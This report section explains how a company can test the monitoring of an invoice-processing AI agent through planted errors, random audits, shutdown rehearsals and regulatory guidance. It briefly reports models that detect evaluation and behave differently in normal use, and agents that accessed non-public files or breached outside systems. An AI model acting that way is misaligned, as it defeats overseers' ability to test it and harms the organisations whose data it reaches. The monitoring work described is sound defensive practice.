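A planted error is a mistake that a tester deliberately puts into the agent's work, so the company already knows the right answer. Such answers are otherwise usually scarce. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises workshops at NIST, the US standards agency, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants complained that they lacked reliable reference data for judging a live system's output. The report also cites research that found correct answers are often late, expensive or nonexistent.

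The wholesaler can run the test without risking its money by setting up several fake suppliers with bank accounts that the wholesaler owns. It should do this some months in advance, because payments to new payees get extra checks. One employee keeps the list of planted errors and reverses their ledger entries before the month closes. The finance manager and the auditor know about the test, but the people who review alerts don't know which invoices are false.

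Suppose the tester plants 30 errors over a month:

| Planted error | Planted | Caught | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same invoice twice, with the number written differently | 6 | 6 | Before payment |
| A price well above the order price | 6 | 6 | Before payment |
| An invoice without a goods receipt | 6 | 6 | Before payment |
| A forged letter with new bank details | 6 | 4 | Before payment |
| A bill for consulting that never took place | 6 | 2 | 9 and 16 days after payment |

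The controls caught 24 errors, or 80 percent. They caught every error that an exact rule covers, but only a third of the false consulting bills. A company that reported only the total would miss this weakness, and a fraudster who noticed it would send only consulting bills.

Thirty errors are also a small sample, so luck affects the result. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for shares, gives a range of true detection rates that fit what the company observed:

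(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught, n is the number of planted errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 30, the middle of the range is 0.766 and the margin is 0.139, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63 to 90 percent. If the controls caught 96 of 120 errors, the range would be 72 to 86 percent. Halving the width of the range therefore takes about four times as many planted errors.

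The results for a single type are even less certain. Catching six of six duplicates is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 61 percent. The formula also treats the errors as independent, but a rule that blocks one duplicate will probably block five similar ones, so the tester learns more from six varied duplicates than from six similar ones.

This uncertainty matters when a company sets a threshold for action. In one of COSO's examples, a model that monitors expenses has to be retrained if its monthly precision or share caught drops below a set level. Suppose the wholesaler sets the level for share caught at 80 percent and plants 30 errors a month. A monitor that catches 80 percent of errors on average would fall below that level in about 39 percent of months by chance. If the company instead acted when the monitor caught fewer than 20 of the 30, it would have a false alarm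 only about once in 40 months, but it would take longer to notice a small decline.

The company should repeat the test whenever someone changes the agent's model, its instructions or a rule. In the expense example, people test the new version alongside the old one, and the control's owner and its reviewers must both approve the change. Using the same 30 errors for both versions removes some of the chance variation, because neither version gets harder errors than the other.

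Monitors can also get worse even if nobody changes them. In an example from COSO, a system for finding duplicate supplier records failed when staff entered new suppliers in a local currency format. The wholesaler could have the same problem after taking on its first foreign supplier.

### Why planted errors may be easier to find

The person who plants the errors often knows the controls and thinks of the same mistakes as their designers. A tester who plants a duplicate because the company has a rule against duplicates learns little when the monitoring catches it, just as the perfect detection rate in the garden-tool ledger meant little.

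Planted documents also tend to be clean. In another of COSO's examples, a tool that extracts clauses from supplier contracts was accurate on clean PDFs but much less accurate on scanned faxes. If the wholesaler plants only clean invoices, it won't learn whether the agent misreads crooked or stained scans.

False documents test whether the agent can be fooled. To test whether the company notices mistakes the agent makes on its own, the tester can alter the agent's output. For example, they could change the document cited for a ledger entry or remove a discrepancy the agent had noted.

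People and models may also behave differently during a test. Staff who expect planted errors read more carefully than usual. Rao and colleagues cite evidence that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them, and these models may behave differently in normal use. A real fraudster can also change the invoice and try again after a refusal.

The wholesaler can make the test harder by copying past errors, especially those it found by accident, and by asking someone who didn't build the controls to choose the rest. Even then, it should treat the 80 percent as optimistic. Simulated attacks didn't reveal the outdated identity policy in Guda and colleagues' deployment, and a tester would have found it only by comparing the agent's copy with the latest version.

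### Check a random sample of unflagged invoices

A random sample of invoices that passed every control can reveal errors that nobody thought to plant. The reviewer checks each invoice against the original documents and phones the warehouse or the supplier if necessary.

Suppose 0.5 percent of the unflagged invoices are wrong. The chance that a random sample of n invoices contains at least one wrong invoice is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. This reaches 95 percent at n = 598, almost exactly the number of invoices the agent processes in three days. Reviewing them at three minutes each takes about 30 hours, or a little under an hour and a half a day over 21 working days.

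If the reviewer finds no errors in the 598 invoices, the company can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.5 percent. However, an error rate of 0.5 percent would mean errors in 21 of the 4,200 monthly invoices, worth €31,500 at the average amount. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent, the reviewer would need to check 2,995 invoices, or about 15 days' worth.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If they recognise only half, they need to check 1,197 invoices for the same 95 percent chance of finding an error. Three minutes is also too short to establish whether a consultant worked the hours on a bill. Checking 100 invoices thoroughly may therefore be better than checking 598 quickly, even though the smaller sample can reliably detect only higher error rates.

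The sample can also be used to estimate the share of real errors that the controls catch. For example, if the controls caught 40 real errors last month and the reviewer found three more in a sample of 598 unflagged invoices, the miss rate in the sample is about 0.5 percent. That suggests around 21 errors got through in the whole month, so the controls caught 40 of about 61, or 66 percent. The Wilson interval for the sample runs from 0.2 to 1.5 percent, or from about 7 to 61 missed errors, so the true share caught could be from about 40 to 85 percent. This estimate is less precise than the one from the planted errors, but it is based on errors that actually occurred at the company.

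The sample must be random, because a reviewer who picks invoices that look interesting learns little about the rest. A company that cares mainly about the amount of money at risk can give each euro, rather than each invoice, the same chance of selection. A €4,000 invoice is then ten times as likely to be in the sample as a €400 one.

### Rehearse a stop

The shutdown plan also needs a test. On an ordinary morning, a bookkeeper orders read-only mode and someone starts a timer. A small test program uses the agent's login to send one harmless request a minute to each system the agent can change. It might pay one cent to the company's own account, email an internal address and edit a dummy record. The shutdown is complete, and the timer stops, when every system refuses the program's requests.

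Suppose that in the first rehearsal the payment program keeps accepting requests for 18 minutes because the bookkeeper can't find the instructions and the finance manager is in a meeting. The agent's limits allow €200,000 an hour, so a serious fault could have cost another €60,000. If a second rehearsal takes two minutes, the possible loss falls to about €6,700. The test may also show that the mail server still accepts messages from the agent because nobody included the server in the plan.

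The rehearsal should also cover the slower steps. Staff can schedule a one-cent transfer for the afternoon and check that the stop cancels it. They can also call the bank on the agreed number, restore last night's ledger on a separate computer and count its entries. At least one rehearsal should take place on a Friday evening, when the people who know the system best may have gone home.

### When detection takes months

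Detection can take months even at companies that build the models. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government in September. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations' systems, in incidents going back to April.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took about two months to learn what its agent had done, and the government found out roughly a month after that. A company should measure these two delays separately, because better monitoring shortens the first, while the second depends on who decides to tell the affected organisation and how quickly. For the wholesaler, the second delay would be the time between discovering a forged letter and warning the supplier it imitates.

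OpenAI and Anthropic are AI developers, so their cases don't show how long an ordinary user of agents, such as a wholesaler, would take. They work with new and experimental models, which makes surprises more likely, but they also have far more expertise in monitoring. The invoice agent has no general access to the web, and the bank sends an independent record of its payments every day, so the wholesaler would probably take much less than two months to find a payment that matches no invoice.

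A false consulting bill could easily go unnoticed for that long, because the invoice, the ledger and the bank statement all agree. At one false €1,500 bill a week, a two-month delay would cost about €13,000. The internal Meta agent that exposed data for two hours did its damage much faster. The company therefore needs to set a target time for each kind of error, based on how quickly the loss grows.

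### What companies do today

The best evidence on current practice predates most of the growth in agents' use. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents, analysed the 86 answers about systems already in production or in a pilot, and interviewed 20 teams. The work ran from April to November 2025.

Most of these agents had little freedom. In the survey, 68 percent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent took fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 used workflows in which developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. The invoice agent makes about 25 tool calls per invoice and usually finishes without anyone intervening, so it is probably more independent than most agents in the study.

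People were also the most common check on quality. Of 31 respondents who described how they evaluated their agents, 74 percent relied on people, 52 percent used a language model as a judge, and 42 percent used rules, with many using more than one method. With so few answers, the true share that relied on people could be anywhere from about 57 to 86 percent. The 74 percent also includes checks during development, so it doesn't mean that people reviewed every live action in three quarters of the systems.

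Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark, a set of tasks with known answers, to measure how often their agents were right. They relied instead on comparisons between versions, users' feedback and monitoring of the live system, so most of them probably couldn't say what share of errors their controls caught. Pan and colleagues found that correctness was hard to measure in some fields. Some teams in regulated fields spent months collecting and labelling data, and one AI agent used in insurance got feedback only when its mistakes led to financial losses or delayed patients' approvals. Code is easier to check because programmers can run and test it. Accounting falls in between, since a bank statement can confirm a payment the next morning but can't show whether the company needed the goods.

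Some teams do use random sampling in practice. Teams that used a language model as a judge had it score its confidence in each response. They sent the low-confidence cases to experts and also checked a random share of the high-confidence ones. Without the random checks, no one would have corrected the judge's high-confidence errors.

Other teams reduced the possible damage instead of measuring it. For example, an agent that investigated system failures could only read the live system and write reports for engineers. This fits the respondents' priorities. Technical performance, including reliability, was the main concern for 38 percent, compliance for 17 percent, and governance for 3 percent. The interviewed teams also put output quality before security, although 69 percent of surveyed agents retrieved confidential data.

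The study is clearly biased because many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks and from events about agents. People with failed projects may also have been less willing to take part. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Agents have become more capable since 2025, so some teams have probably relaxed their limits on how many steps an agent can take.

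Consultancies report a similar gap, but their evidence is weaker. Deloitte writes that 25 percent of organisations have a fully implemented AI governance programme and 21 percent have a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Deloitte sells advice on this subject, and organisations may disagree about what "mature" means. A company could also have a complete set of policies without ever testing whether a monitor finds a duplicate payment.

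### The missing logging standard

Srikumar and Nguyen call for a shared format for traces that would also settle who may read the logs and how long companies keep them. Companies still lack such a format. The problem is partly organisational, because the model's provider, the software vendor and the customer may each hold part of the record without sharing it.

The experts at NIST's workshops described the same difficulty. According to Rao and colleagues, they found it hard to combine logs from distributed systems and wanted a security and monitoring standard that works across providers. They were also unsure what to measure, and some didn't know what to do after a monitor found something unusual. Because these experts chose to attend, their complaints don't show how many companies have the problem, but they suggest that it isn't limited to beginners.

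OpenTelemetry's conventions may eventually fill much of this gap. For now, the wholesaler runs only one agent, so it can connect its own records by invoice number. A shared standard will matter more when the wholesaler changes providers or asks an outside firm to test the monitoring. To prepare, it can require each provider by contract to supply complete logs in a documented format. Srikumar and Nguyen also claim that engineering budgets, not risks, currently determine what companies monitor. They give no figures, but a company can check whether this is true of its own monitoring by comparing what it spends on monitoring each agent with the most money that agent could lose.

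### What official guidance requires

Most official guidance on monitoring agents is voluntary, and the binding rules cover only certain industries and uses. Rao and colleagues' report for NIST documents problems but sets no requirements. It divides monitoring into six areas, including whether a system still works as intended, is secure, and complies with the law. A White House budget office memo sets separate requirements for continuous monitoring by US federal agencies.

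COSO's paper is more practical. It recommends regular accuracy checks, periodic tests with historical and hypothetical data, and a log of each problem, its cause, the correction and the follow-up test. When management relies on an AI system's output to show that a financial control works, the paper calls for stronger evidence, including a record of the model's version and an explanation of how the company chose its samples. These requirements may be lighter if an employee redoes the work on a sample and documents the review. COSO is a private body, so none of this is law, but American listed companies have to report on their internal controls, and most use COSO's general framework to do so.

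IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, covers organisations that build their own agents and those that buy them. MDDI, the digital ministry, describes it as guidance in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA recommends testing before use whether agents execute tasks accurately, comply with policies and use tools correctly, then introducing them gradually with continuous monitoring. It accepts that people can't continuously oversee every workflow at scale.

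IMDA also recommends regular audits of human oversight, including how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. If the wholesaler's approver accepts every payment within five seconds, they are probably not reading the requests. A low refusal rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, so the tester can plant a few false payments among the 16 daily approvals and see whether the approver refuses them.

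American brokers have more specific supervision. Guda and colleagues list FINRA's 2026 guidance on agents as one source of duties in regulated finance. FINRA's supervision rules bind its member firms whether a person or a program does the work, but they don't cover a wholesaler.

The EU's AI Act will be binding for uses that it classes as high-risk, such as assessing consumers' creditworthiness or screening job applicants. Article 12 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to make them record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system and stop it, and Guda and colleagues note that more oversight is required as the system's autonomy increases. Under Article 26, a company that uses a high-risk system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, report serious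 incidents, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. Paying supplier invoices isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so the duties probably wouldn't cover the invoice agent. That could change if the wholesaler also let an agent decide which consumers may buy on credit.

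| Source | Is it binding? | Whom it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST report | No | Anyone who monitors AI in use | Which methods, thresholds and schedules to use |
| COSO | No, but auditors may refer to it | Any organisation that uses generative AI | Sample sizes and acceptable error rates |
| IMDA | No | Organisations that deploy agents | Its summary sets no detection rate or deadline |
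| FINRA | Its rules are, for member firms | American brokers | How many errors a monitor has to catch |
| EU AI Act | Yes, from the postponed dates | Providers and users of high-risk systems | How accurate and fast monitoring has to be |

The wholesaler therefore has to choose its own target, which it can base on the loss it is willing to accept. Suppose that without controls, the agent would make five wrong payments a day of €1,500 each. That is €157,500 over 21 working days. If the controls catch 80 percent, the wholesaler loses €31,500 a month, assuming it recovers nothing. To keep the loss under €5,000, they would have to catch about 97 percent. To show this with 95 percent confidence, the wholesaler would have to plant 99 errors and the controls would have to catch all of them, so it may be easier to reduce the number of errors the agent makes.
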